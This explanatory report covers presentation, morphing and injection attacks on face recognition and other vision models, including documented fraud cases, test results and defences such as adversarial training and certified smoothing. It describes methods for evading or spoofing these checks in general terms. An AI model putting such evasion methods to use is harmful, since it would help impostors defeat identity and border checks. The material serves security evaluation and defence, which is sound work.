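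attacks accepted (APCER) = fake faces passed as genuine / all fake faces shown

genuine users rejected (BPCER) = real faces taken for fakes / all real faces shown

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, so a supplier who quotes only one rate reveals very little about a system's accuracy. Testers usually fix one rate at a level such as 1% and report the other.

To get in, an attacker needs a fake that the product accepts as real and that matches the right person. A good photo of the victim usually matches. Both rates are per attempt, and attackers can often try again. If a product accepts 2% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

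### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers for NIST, using about 20,000 pictures and videos of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. All 82 algorithms were meant to detect impersonation, and 27 were also meant to detect evasion, where the person only wants to avoid recognition. The table gives the lowest share of attacks that any algorithm accepted when it rejected 1% of genuine faces.

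| Attack | Impersonation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | – | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | – | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | – | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | – | 5.2% |

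These figures overstate how well a single product would perform, because the best algorithm differs from row to row and a buyer normally gets only one. The zero for silicone masks also comes from only 207 pictures. Even if the pictures were independent, the true rate could be about 1.5%, and the estimate is less certain than that because they presumably show far fewer than 207 masks.

Zooming in on a photo or screen made every algorithm perform worse, some much worse. Some had presumably learned to detect the edge of a tablet or the hands holding it, which an attacker can easily keep out of the picture.

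NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect, so a border agency can find out which attacks these products handle well. The best algorithm missed 62% of type 4 evasion attempts, but the agency cannot find out what type 4 is. All the attacks are described in public sources, so the developers could have prepared for them.

Ngan and colleagues also added up the scores from four of the more accurate algorithms. The combination beat the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation and most kinds of evasion, which suggests that different algorithms miss different attacks.

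The test covered only software that examines a stored picture. It left out infrared and depth cameras, systems that require the user to blink or turn their head, and injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a digital picture or video into the software. The results are still relevant to borders because some checkpoints send an ordinary camera picture to a server and rely on software like this.

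### Live tests by Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests products with volunteers and phones. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes a demonstration that tested 21 liveness systems with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Four systems stopped every attack. The median system accepted 2% of printouts and screens, but the worst accepted 88%.

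Six of the 21 were active systems, which ask the user to do something. The median active system passed only 85% of genuine users, and the error rate was 20% for people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% for younger adults. A separate part of the demonstration tested matching between selfies and identity documents. Impostors who shared their victim's demographic characteristics succeeded ten times as often as random ones, so choosing a demographically similar victim is an effective attack in itself.

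DHS ran a follow-up in 2025, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports the results for six active and 12 passive systems. Three active systems met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, but only one passive system did. That system, Paravision's, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly more than DHS allowed.

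DHS published both sets of results without the suppliers' names. Suppliers that do well tend to identify themselves, but the supplier whose product accepted 88% of printouts and screens has no reason to. A police force or border agency that wants a particular product's result has to ask the supplier.

### Why accurate face matchers accept morphs

A morph exploits the tolerance that a face matcher needs to recognise people whose appearance has changed. Suppose the templates of two strangers are typically a distance of 1 apart, and a perfect morph lies halfway, 0.5 from each. An accurate matcher can accept anything within 0.6 and still rarely confuse two people, so it matches the morph to both contributors. A poorer matcher might need a limit of 0.4 to keep strangers out, so it would reject the morph, along with many genuine travellers.

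*Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022) calls this the morphing attack paradox. NIST measures a matcher's vulnerability to morphs as the share of morphs that match both contributors when the matcher wrongly matches only 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, which reports on a May 2026 workshop, the ordinary miss rates of the leading developers' matchers have fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs has fallen little, if at all.

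That measure doesn't show whether a morph would work at a different gate or on a second attempt. A newer measure, morphing attack potential, counts how many matchers a morph fools and with how many photos of each contributor. Busch gives an example in which 85% of morphs fool at least one of four matchers with at least one photo, but only 28% fool all four with all five photos. A smuggler who sells a passport for a journey through several airports needs a morph that fools every matcher with every photo.

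### Morph detectors and NIST's guidance

Since the matcher is a weak defence, an agency can add software that looks for morphs. Single-image detectors search the suspect photo for traces of blending. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, report that these detectors work well on morphing methods they were trained on and often very poorly on new ones. Two-image detectors compare the suspect photo with one known to be genuine, such as a picture taken at the border gate, and their accuracy is more consistent.

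NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing evaluation with results updated in January 2026, also measures both the share of morphs that a detector misses and the share of genuine photos that it wrongly flags. According to Biometric Update's account of the May workshop, one of the leading two-image detectors would catch roughly 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photo in 100.

If a million travellers passed through gates with this detector and 100 of them carried morphed passports, it would flag 72 of those 100 and about 10,000 honest travellers, so only about one flag in 140 would be correct. NIST's Mei Ngan suggested at the workshop that agencies could first run such detectors behind the scenes and investigate the flagged cases afterwards. That seems sensible, because the gates would otherwise send thousands of people to a staffed desk for every few dozen morphs caught.

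Passport offices could also use the face search they already have to detect morphs. A morph submitted for a renewal tends to match the applicant's old photo well, but less well than a genuine new photo would, and it may also match a second person. NIST tested this in 2022 with one stored photo per person. At one false flag per 100 genuine searches, the best methods detected 92% of morphs if both contributors were in the database and 77% if only the applicant was. At one false flag per 1,000, the rates fell to 74% and 65%.

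The 2025 guidance also explains what to do after a flag. At a border, officers should take a new, high-quality photo of the traveller and compare three pictures: the passport photo M, the original gate photo X and the new photo Y. If s is the similarity score, an officer would expect

s(M, X) < s(M, Y) < s(X, Y)

because the new photo is better than the gate photo and the two taken on the same day should match best. If s(M, Y) is still far below what the same person normally scores and the passport is fairly new, the photo may be a morph. With a passport that is nearly ten years old, ageing could explain the low score equally well.

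Ngan and Grother let each agency set the detector's threshold according to its risk and how many cases its staff can investigate. They suggest, for example, that an airport might offset the extra false alarms by making its face matcher slightly less strict, while accepting that more impostors could get through. That example is harder to defend, because a less strict matcher also accepts more morphs, which could undo part of the detector's benefit.

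The guidance describes trusted photography, where the agency or a vetted photographer takes the picture, as one of the most effective defences. Relying on border guards to notice morphs would be much weaker. In a study described in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, untrained people accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended morphs as photos of the fraudster. Explaining morphs to them beforehand improved the result by only 10%, and other studies found that people who check faces for a living do no better.

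### Police accuracy tests have no attackers

Published accuracy tests of police face recognition do not include attackers. In the National Physical Laboratory's Corsight evaluation, for instance, the volunteers walked past the cameras normally, so the hit rates do not measure how the system performs against someone in a silicone mask.

The NIST test doesn't fill the gap because its attackers stood alone in front of a fixed camera and looked straight at it, as they would at a passport gate. The other test took place on the street but included no attackers. A police force could cheaply combine the two by asking some of the volunteers in its next trial to hide from the cameras with everyday items such as caps and glasses, and reporting their results separately.

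### Genuine passports with morphed photos

In 2018, German activists obtained an authentic passport with a photo that blended one of their members with Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. They did it to make a point, whereas the Slovenian cases were commercial.

Matjaž Torkar, a Slovenian police officer, described cases of passport fraud using morphed photos at conferences in 2021 and 2022. According to his written answers in NIST's *Q and A Log Day3* (2022), a criminal group gathered customers and looked for a Slovenian citizen who resembled each one. The passport was genuine and carried the Slovenian's details, but its photo was a morph of the two faces, so the customer could also use it. Busch says the customers were Albanian citizens who travelled through Vienna and Warsaw to Canada. Police had found more than 40 cases in the 12 months before September 2021.

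Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022) reports that the travellers planned to claim refugee status in Canada and paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros. The cases appear to have begun in 2020, when officials caught several passengers on the same flight. The passengers had already passed through automatic gates when an alert Polish border guard noticed one of them. The group might have gone unnoticed for longer if it had put each customer on a different flight.

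Investigators later obtained two of the passports and found that the fingerprints stored on the chip matched those of the Slovenian owner. According to NIST's log, this helped police to prosecute the owner. A fingerprint check at the gate would probably have exposed the traveller, because a morph changes only the face.

These cases are a poor guide to how common morphing is. iMARS, an EU research project on morphing, asked 20 agencies, including passport offices and border police, in 19 countries. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reports that about half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five. Slovenia's 40 cases don't fit either group, so either Slovenia did not answer or the agency that answered was not the one that had found them. Some agencies had recorded more than a hundred cases of other kinds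 of photo manipulation. Most of the morphs had been found by people rather than software.

### Screens, wigs and hijacked cameras

*Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* (Prince, 2025), a presentation by the Australian Department of Home Affairs, gives the most detailed official account of attacks on a face check in use. Travellers can apply for Australia's electronic travel authority with a phone app that takes a live picture of their face. The department suspects that most of these attacks came from travel and immigration agents, who applied on behalf of absent clients and had only a photo to show the camera.

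Prince sorts the attacks by difficulty:

- Trivial: photographing a printed picture or a computer screen, tilting it until the app accepts it, or covering the lips in the picture with a finger.
- Simple: changing the background colour, adding a digital moustache, or laying the agent's own photo over the one in a passport without a readable chip, so that the agent's live face matches it.
- Sophisticated: running the app on software that imitates a phone and giving it altered pictures, some of them apparently morphs.

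The suspected morphs had an obvious weakness, which was that they all merged the middle of the traveller's face into a picture of the same man in a yellow shirt. Whoever made them probably did this to satisfy the app's picture-quality checks as well as its face match. The department could not confirm the morphing because it had no original pictures for comparison. The presentation also gives no totals, so it shows which methods people used but not how often they succeeded.

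The Chinese tax fraud was more elaborate. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, two people obtained high-resolution face photos and personal details and used software to turn the photos into videos with movements such as blinking. They then used a modified phone to feed these videos to a local government tax system's face check as if they came from the phone's camera. This let them open accounts, which they used to issue false invoices through a shell company.

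ATLAS lists the proceeds as $77 million from 2018 onwards. News reports of the prosecution in 2021 gave about the same sum, 500 million yuan, but as the value of the invoices, which is not necessarily what the pair earned. The attack was an injection attack, which the NIST test of 82 algorithms did not cover, so a good score in that test would not show whether a product can resist one.

The attack in a third ATLAS case needed no software. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million. He got fake driving licences with other people's details and photos of himself in wigs, then wore the same wig for the selfie that the identity service ID.me compared with the licence. The face matcher was right each time, because both pictures showed the same man. The failure was in accepting the fake licences, and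 document checking is still weak. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that none of seven document-checking systems in the 2025 tests was robust.

None of the published accounts of these cases mentions gradients. The Slovenian group and the German activists blended photos, the Australian agents used screens and picture editing, and the Chinese pair bypassed the camera. Some of the tools contain neural networks trained with gradients, but training a network is different from calculating how to change a picture so that a particular face matcher fails.

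### What Europol and the incident databases record

Europol's recent threat assessments deal mainly with how criminals use AI, and much less with how they attack it. The *EU Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) describes AI as a tool for fraud, impersonation and the production of child sexual abuse material. The *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment* of the same year concentrates on the trade in stolen data, which is indirectly relevant because the Chinese fraud depended on other people's photos and personal details. *Biometric Vulnerabilities* (2025), by Europol's Innovation Lab, is more directly relevant. It explains to police investigators how presentation attacks on face, fingerprint and other biometric systems work, but does not count cases.

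MITRE ATLAS labels its case studies either as incidents, which occurred outside testing, or as exercises, in which researchers or testers attacked a system to find its weaknesses. In one exercise, MITRE's own team attacked a commercial face identification service with a physical pattern that it had optimised on substitute models. Counting incidents and exercises together therefore overstates how often criminals use such methods.

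The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Its entries on police face recognition include wrongful arrests after false matches, which are errors, not attacks. A successful evasion attack rarely produces a news story, because nobody is arrested and nothing visibly breaks. The database can therefore show that a type of incident has happened at least once, but its totals can't show how common attacks are compared with accidents.

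### Three explanations for few reports

A low number of reports may mean that there are few attacks, that nobody notices them or that those who do keep quiet. If A is the number of attacks, d the share that somebody detects and p the share of those that become public, then the number of public cases is

R = A · d · p

The number of public cases doesn't show how many attacks took place. Five public cases could come from 10 attacks, all detected and half of them published, or from 5,000 attacks, with 1% detected and a tenth of those published.

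For morphs, d is probably low, because people found most of the known cases and people are bad at recognising morphs. For patterns that hide someone from a police camera, d may be close to zero unless a guard notices the pattern, because a successful evasion causes no alert. Attacks that impersonate someone or flood a system with false alerts leave more traces, so the lack of reported cases is somewhat better evidence that these attacks are rare.

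Secrecy makes incidents less likely to be publicly recorded. Agencies don't want to advertise attack methods that work, and suppliers don't want to lose customers. NIST doesn't name the attacks that most products miss, which is reasonable because naming them would also advertise methods that work.

Running a detector on old records would help to estimate A, but only if somebody investigates the flags. Among a million travellers, a detector that flags 1% of genuine photos would raise about 10,000 flags even if there were no morphs, give or take 100 by chance. A hundred morphs would add about 71 flags, which is less than the chance variation. An agency could instead thoroughly check a random sample of 500 flagged cases, which would at least set an upper limit on how many morphs it had let through.

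### What practitioners say about preparing

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, from small companies to large corporations and government bodies. Of these, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The organisations worried most about poisoning, while research papers at the time concentrated on evasion.

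Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023). Organisations that had encountered threats or expected to become a target had more defences in place, but the researchers found nothing that predicted which organisations would be exposed. Practitioners who already knew about machine learning security also perceived the threats differently. This is a problem for any such survey, because a respondent who has never heard of a backdoor is unlikely to report one.

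*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), a larger survey from the same research group, asked 271 practitioners how they use AI and compared their answers with the threat models used in research. Every kind of attack in the literature applied to at least one practitioner's system, but researchers often assumed access to data or models that attackers would seldom have in practice. In another study that year, the group could gather only 32 AI security incidents, many of them caused by neglect of ordinary security practice.

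These surveys cover industry in general, and their participants are people who agreed to talk about security, so the figure of 25 out of 28 should not be applied to police forces. The iMARS questionnaire is closer to public security. Of 19 agencies, 15 answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked whether they would test the project's morph detectors. That shows interest, but an agency can answer "maybe" without committing to much, and Biometric Update does not report the two answers separately.

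### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known explanation for the gap between research and practice in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, which is usually a simple one. In one case study, they examined phishing pages that had evaded a commercial machine-learning detector. The pages used tricks such as cropping or blurring a company's logo, which don't require a copy of the model. They conclude that security teams have understandably given priority to other problems. They want researchers to state what an attack costs and to work with industry, not to abandon the subject. RAND came to a similar conclusion about military vehicles.

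The face cases support this. Someone who can pass a face check by photographing a screen would waste effort by making an optimised pattern. The Slovenian customers paid up to 30,000 euros each, so the group could have afforded a more technical attack, but it chose photo blending because that was enough.

The evidence comes from attacks that somebody recognised, so it could overrepresent crude ones. An analyst can see a blurred logo or a tablet's edge, but may mistake a small change calculated from gradients for compression or camera noise. This bias would weaken any claim about the proportions of crude and subtle attacks, but it can't explain why simple attacks keep succeeding.

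The cost argument also depends on conditions that can change. The evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues dates from when attackers had to write the code themselves or pay for it. AI assistants can now write it, as they did for the number-plate borders in Texas. If suppliers fix the simple weaknesses, as those behind the best products in the DHS tests have largely done for screens and printouts, attackers will have more reason to use the next cheapest attack.

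In the Australian cases, Prince describes agents who tilted the picture or moved the camera a little at a time until the app accepted it, and calls this "hill climbing". A black-box attack on a neural network similarly changes the input slightly, keeps the change if the result improves, and repeats. The agents were searching for the direction in which the score rises, though without calculating a gradient. They needed only a phone, a screen and an app that allowed repeated attempts.

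## Tests of defences built into the model

Suppliers can make a model harder to attack by training it on pictures altered to fool it, building it so that they can prove a limit on what an attacker can achieve, or adding a second model to check for suspicious inputs. Researchers have tested these defences mostly on standard sets of photographs, and much less on images of faces, number plates or baggage.

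### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training reduces the average loss on the same pictures after an attack has made each of them as hard as the threat model allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this aim as

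min over θ of the average of [max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y)]

As in the gradient attacks, J is the loss on picture x with the correct label y. The attacker's change is δ, and S is the set of changes that the threat model permits. In the most common test, S contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The inner maximum is an attack on the network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked pictures.

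Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. Training repeats this loop for each small batch of pictures:

1. Add a random permitted change to each picture.
2. Run about ten steps of projected gradient descent to increase the network's loss on it.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures.

Each batch needs a fresh attack, because the parameters have changed and the old alterations may no longer be the worst ones.

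Mądry and colleagues checked the approximation by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures but at nearly the same loss, which suggests that attacks using gradients will seldom find one with a much higher loss. This is good evidence but not proof, so a stronger attack could still lower the measured accuracy.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation needed for each step of adversarial training at nine times that of an ordinary training step. Training their best model to sort tiny photographs into ten categories took 300 million artificial pictures, 6,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

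That model was still the best on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, in April 2026. RobustBench tests defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records the result of any stronger attack that researchers report. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
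| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Adversarial training works against the attack it was meant for, but even the best model gets more than a quarter of attacked pictures wrong when there are ten categories. With 100 categories, the best model on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of ordinary pictures and 42.66% of attacked ones. A face matcher has to tell apart far more than 100 people, so the ten-category results probably overstate how much adversarial training could help one.

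More computing power alone will not solve this. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off at about 90% accuracy under attack. In a small study, they found that people also reach only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because about one in ten no longer looks like its original category. Matching people with today's methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

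Robust models are also known to be less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* compares them with ordinary models of the same design and finds that their accuracy on ImageNet is 8.5 percentage points lower on average.

### When the attack differs from the training

The training covers only the changes in S. A printed patch that turns a white pixel black changes that pixel's value by 255 steps, about 32 times the usual limit, so the change is outside S.

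Even a very small change to a picture can fall outside the range of changes a network was trained on. The largest permitted change to a CIFAR-10 picture moves all 3,072 values by 8 steps out of 255, which gives it a straight-line length of 1.74 when values run from 0 to 1. Moving a single value by half the scale gives a length of 0.5, less than a third of that, but the network's training included nothing like it. RobustBench therefore ranks models separately for changes limited by the largest shift in any single value and changes limited by straight-line length.

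Adversarially trained models can even do worse than ordinary ones on other kinds of input, as Ford and colleagues found with low-contrast pictures and Jia and colleagues found with misleading stickers. A supplier could add patches to S, but would have to guess their size and shape, and someone could still use a different kind of pattern.

Adversarial training helps against attackers who don't have access to the model. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of pictures correctly against their strongest white-box attack, but over 64% when the attack was made using a different network. Someone walking past a police camera is more like the second attacker. But even the second attacker could change each pixel separately, by up to 8 steps of brightness, which nobody can do with clothing.

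### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

A certified defence comes with a lower limit on a model's accuracy under any attack of a given size, while testing the model with particular attacks gives only an upper limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result for one such defence. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small deliberate change to the picture has little effect on the vote, because the noise is much larger than the change.

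Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and pB the share that get the runner-up. No change with a straight-line length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the same function of the bell curve as in the noise formula of Ford and colleagues. With σ at 0.5, pA at 0.9 and pB at 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so

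R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof is based on the worst model that would still give these shares. With two categories, this is a linear model whose boundary is at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the picture a distance s, the share of copies this model gets right falls from 90% to Φ(1.28 − s/0.5). That is 75% when s is 0.3 and 50%, a tied vote, when s is 0.64. Any other model with the same shares does at least as well. The proof assumes nothing else about the model, so a supplier can apply smoothing to a network of any design.

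A radius of 0.64 is much smaller than it sounds. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker changes them all equally, each can move by only

0.64 / √150,528 = 0.00165

on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.4 of a brightness step. An ordinary image file cannot even store such a small change. If the attacker concentrates the change on a patch covering 2% of the picture, each value inside the patch can move by about 3 steps. A bold printed pattern moves many of them by 100 or more, so this certificate says almost nothing about it.

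The certificate also shows only that the answer will not change, not that it is right. A smoothed face matcher could mistake a passer-by for a wanted person and still have a large certified radius for that answer. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tried to improve certified accuracy by choosing the noise level separately for each picture. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. A second smoothed model picks the noise level and has its own certificate that a small change to the picture will not alter the choice. The table compares results on ImageNet. Cohen's column uses the best noise level for each radius, while the other two columns each show a single system tested by Sun and colleagues.

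| Certified radius | Cohen and colleagues | Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | Noise chosen per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | – | 34.8% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% | 17.0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | – | – |

The abstract of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports relative gains on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over another method that adapts the noise. The simpler system with fixed noise was slightly better at every radius up to 1.5, but it can't certify a radius of 2.0 at all. With 10,000 noisy copies and σ at 0.5, the largest radius that can be certified with 99.9% confidence is about 1.6, even if every copy gets the same answer.

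Certificates also take a lot of computing, because the system has to estimate pA from many copies of each picture. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet. At that speed, one graphics card would need about 40 days to certify the 31,360 faces that passed the Metropolitan Police's cameras one afternoon in Wood Green. Newer hardware and fewer copies reduce the time considerably, though Sun and colleagues still needed 14 seconds per picture for ordinary smoothing and 23 for their own method.

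A camera could instead use smoothing without calculating certificates. With 100 copies, Cohen's system took 0.15 seconds per picture, but it gave no answer for 12% of them because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause this by pushing the vote towards a tie. A passport gate would then send the traveller to a staffed desk, but a police camera would probably raise no alert, so somebody on the watchlist could pass undetected.

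### Certificates against patches

A patch attacker can change a small area of a picture as much as they like but leaves the rest alone. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses this limit by placing a blank square over the picture in 36 positions in turn, spaced so that at least one hides the entire patch, wherever it is. It then classifies all 36 masked pictures.

If all the answers agree, the system returns that answer. If a few disagree with the majority, either the attack has fooled most of them or a mask has hidden something important. The system settles this with a second round. It keeps the mask that produced the unusual answer and adds another mask in each of the 36 positions:

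- If the first mask had hidden the patch, the picture is now clean, and all the second-round answers should agree with the unusual one.
- If it had not, one of the second masks will hide the patch, and the answer will usually change. The system then rejects the unusual answer.

When no unusual answer passes this check, the system returns the majority answer.

Xiang and colleagues prove that if the model classifies a clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, no patch up to the assumed size can make the system misclassify it. With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations to check, including single masks. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence.

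On ImageNet, the best version classified 83.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, less than one percentage point below comparable undefended models. Earlier certified defences against patches had managed only about 55%. The best version certified 62.1% of the pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, and 66.4% against one covering 1%. On an easier set with ten categories, it certified 97.5% against the 1% patch.

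The main drawback is therefore the extra computing rather than a loss of ordinary accuracy. The system runs the model 36 times on a picture that causes no disagreement and up to 1,296 times on one that causes a lot. Fewer masks would make it faster, but each mask would have to be bigger to leave no gaps.

For a patch covering 2% of a picture 224 pixels wide, the paper's formula requires masks 64 pixels wide, each covering about 8% of the picture. An object smaller than that can disappear behind a single mask. This would be a serious problem in baggage screening, because a model can't recognise a knife hidden by a mask, and the defence can certify a picture only if the model answers correctly under every pair of masks.

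The assumed patch size is also a problem for cameras that watch people, because a pattern covering the front of a T-shirt takes up far more than 2% of a picture cropped to its wearer. Xiang and colleagues also tested larger patches, other shapes and pairs of patches, but every certificate depends on a limit that the defender has to set in advance. The check also requires the correct label, so a police force could certify some of its test pictures but not a picture of an unknown passer-by.

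*ObjectSeeker* (2022) applies masking to object detection, which is closer to what a security camera does. The method covers everything on one side of a vertical or horizontal line, repeats this for many lines and runs an ordinary detector on each masked picture. Some of the masks remove the patch completely, and the detector can then find the object from what remains. A final step removes duplicate boxes. The certificate applies to particular objects and only to attacks that try to hide them.

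If someone wears a patch on their chest, for example, the mask that removes everything below the neck leaves the detector with just a head. The defence can work only if the detector recognises people from such fragments. Such a detector may also mistake more things for people, which an operator would notice as false alarms.

### Certificates for several sensors

Sites that combine ordinary cameras with thermal or depth cameras need a certificate that covers changes to both inputs at once. MMCert, a method published in 2024, provides one by randomly keeping a small number of pixels, or other basic elements, from each input and running the model on those alone. It repeats this many times and returns the most common answer.

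An attack can influence only the samples that contain at least one altered pixel. Suppose that the system keeps 50 pixels from each of two cameras and that an attacker has altered 0.5% of the pixels in each picture. The share of samples without any altered pixel is about

0.995⁵⁰ × 0.995⁵⁰ = 0.61

so the attacker can change at most 39% of the votes. If the right answer had more than 89% of the votes before the attack, it still has a majority afterwards. But if the attacker alters 2% of each picture, only 13% of the samples remain untouched, and the certificate fails. Keeping fewer pixels would restore it, though the model would then have less to go on.

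MMCert's developers tested it on finding the road in colour and depth images of driving scenes, and on recognising emotions from video and sound. Neither task is much like spotting an intruder with a thermal camera. The adversarial clothing that Zhu and colleagues tested also covers most of the wearer's body, so a useful certificate would have to allow for far more altered pixels than this example does.

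### Detectors of suspicious inputs

A supplier can also leave the main model unchanged and add a detector that warns when an input looks manipulated. Liveness and morph detectors do this for faces. For other inputs, a detector may look for unusual textures, check whether slightly blurring the picture changes the model's answer, or compare the outputs of two models that should agree.

GuardAI, an EU research project on AI in vehicles, drones and other equipment that processes data on board, is developing several defences of this kind. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes one that compares the output of an object detector with that of a second model, which labels every pixel of the same picture. If one model detects a person where the other detects only pavement, something may be wrong. In a crowd, however,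 the models can also disagree because one person is partly behind another.

False alarms make such detectors hard to use in busy places. Suppose a detector flags 90% of people wearing adversarial patterns and 1% of everyone else. If ten of the 31,360 people in Wood Green had worn such patterns, it would have flagged about 9 of them and 314 others, so only one flag in 36 would have been correct. The face matcher raised 22 alerts that day, so officers would have received about 15 times as many pattern warnings as face-match alerts. To keep false flags down to 22, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.07%.

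The rate is also likely to rise where police use cameras. Streets are full of printed T-shirts, umbrellas and advertisements, and most of these may be missing from the tidy photographs used to train a detector.

Attackers who know about a detector can design an input that fools both it and the main model. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detection methods this way and got past all of them.

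GuardAI is also studying infrared as a fallback when an attack disrupts the ordinary camera. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating a mismatch between visible and thermal camera detections as a warning. Both ideas should work against a printed patch that leaves the wearer's heat pattern unchanged. They would do little against clothing that hides people from both cameras, because neither camera would detect the wearer and there would be no mismatch.

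### How weak tests misled the field

Researchers published many defences that seemed to stop nearly all attacks but turned out to stop very few. They had usually tested each defence against a standard attack that it happened to disrupt, without adapting the attack to get around the defence.

Suppose, as a simple example, that a system rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel then usually makes no difference to the output, so the calculated slope is zero and a gradient attack makes no progress. The model appears perfectly robust, although altered pictures that it misclassifies still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by ignoring it when calculating the slopes.

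Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this effect "obfuscated gradients". They examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on it. Their adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partially. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and one of them was the method of Mądry and colleagues.

After that, adaptive attacks became a normal part of testing. Tramèr and others (2020) retested 13 newer defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, even though most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. A developer's own adaptive test is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, because the developer has little incentive to keep looking for an attack that succeeds. Tramèr and others chose the 13 as instructive examples rather than at random, so the result does not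 mean that every published defence fails. Most later retests of defences for language models have also got past them.

Such failures are visible on RobustBench. Four published defences on its CIFAR-10 list are right on between 0% and 1.35% of attacked pictures, although all four do well on ordinary ones. In other cases, even AutoAttack was too generous, and an attack adapted to the defence lowered the result:

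| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the model of Bartoldson and colleagues | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The first of these would top the table if models were ranked by their AutoAttack figure, and *VanillaBench*, which uses only that figure, describes it as the most robust model. Under the strongest known attack, it is slightly less robust than the model it was added to. RobustBench treats standard and adaptive tests as complementary. With a standard test, researchers can compare many models quickly, but developers may end up designing defences to pass it. Adaptive tests take much longer, and each has to suit a particular defence.

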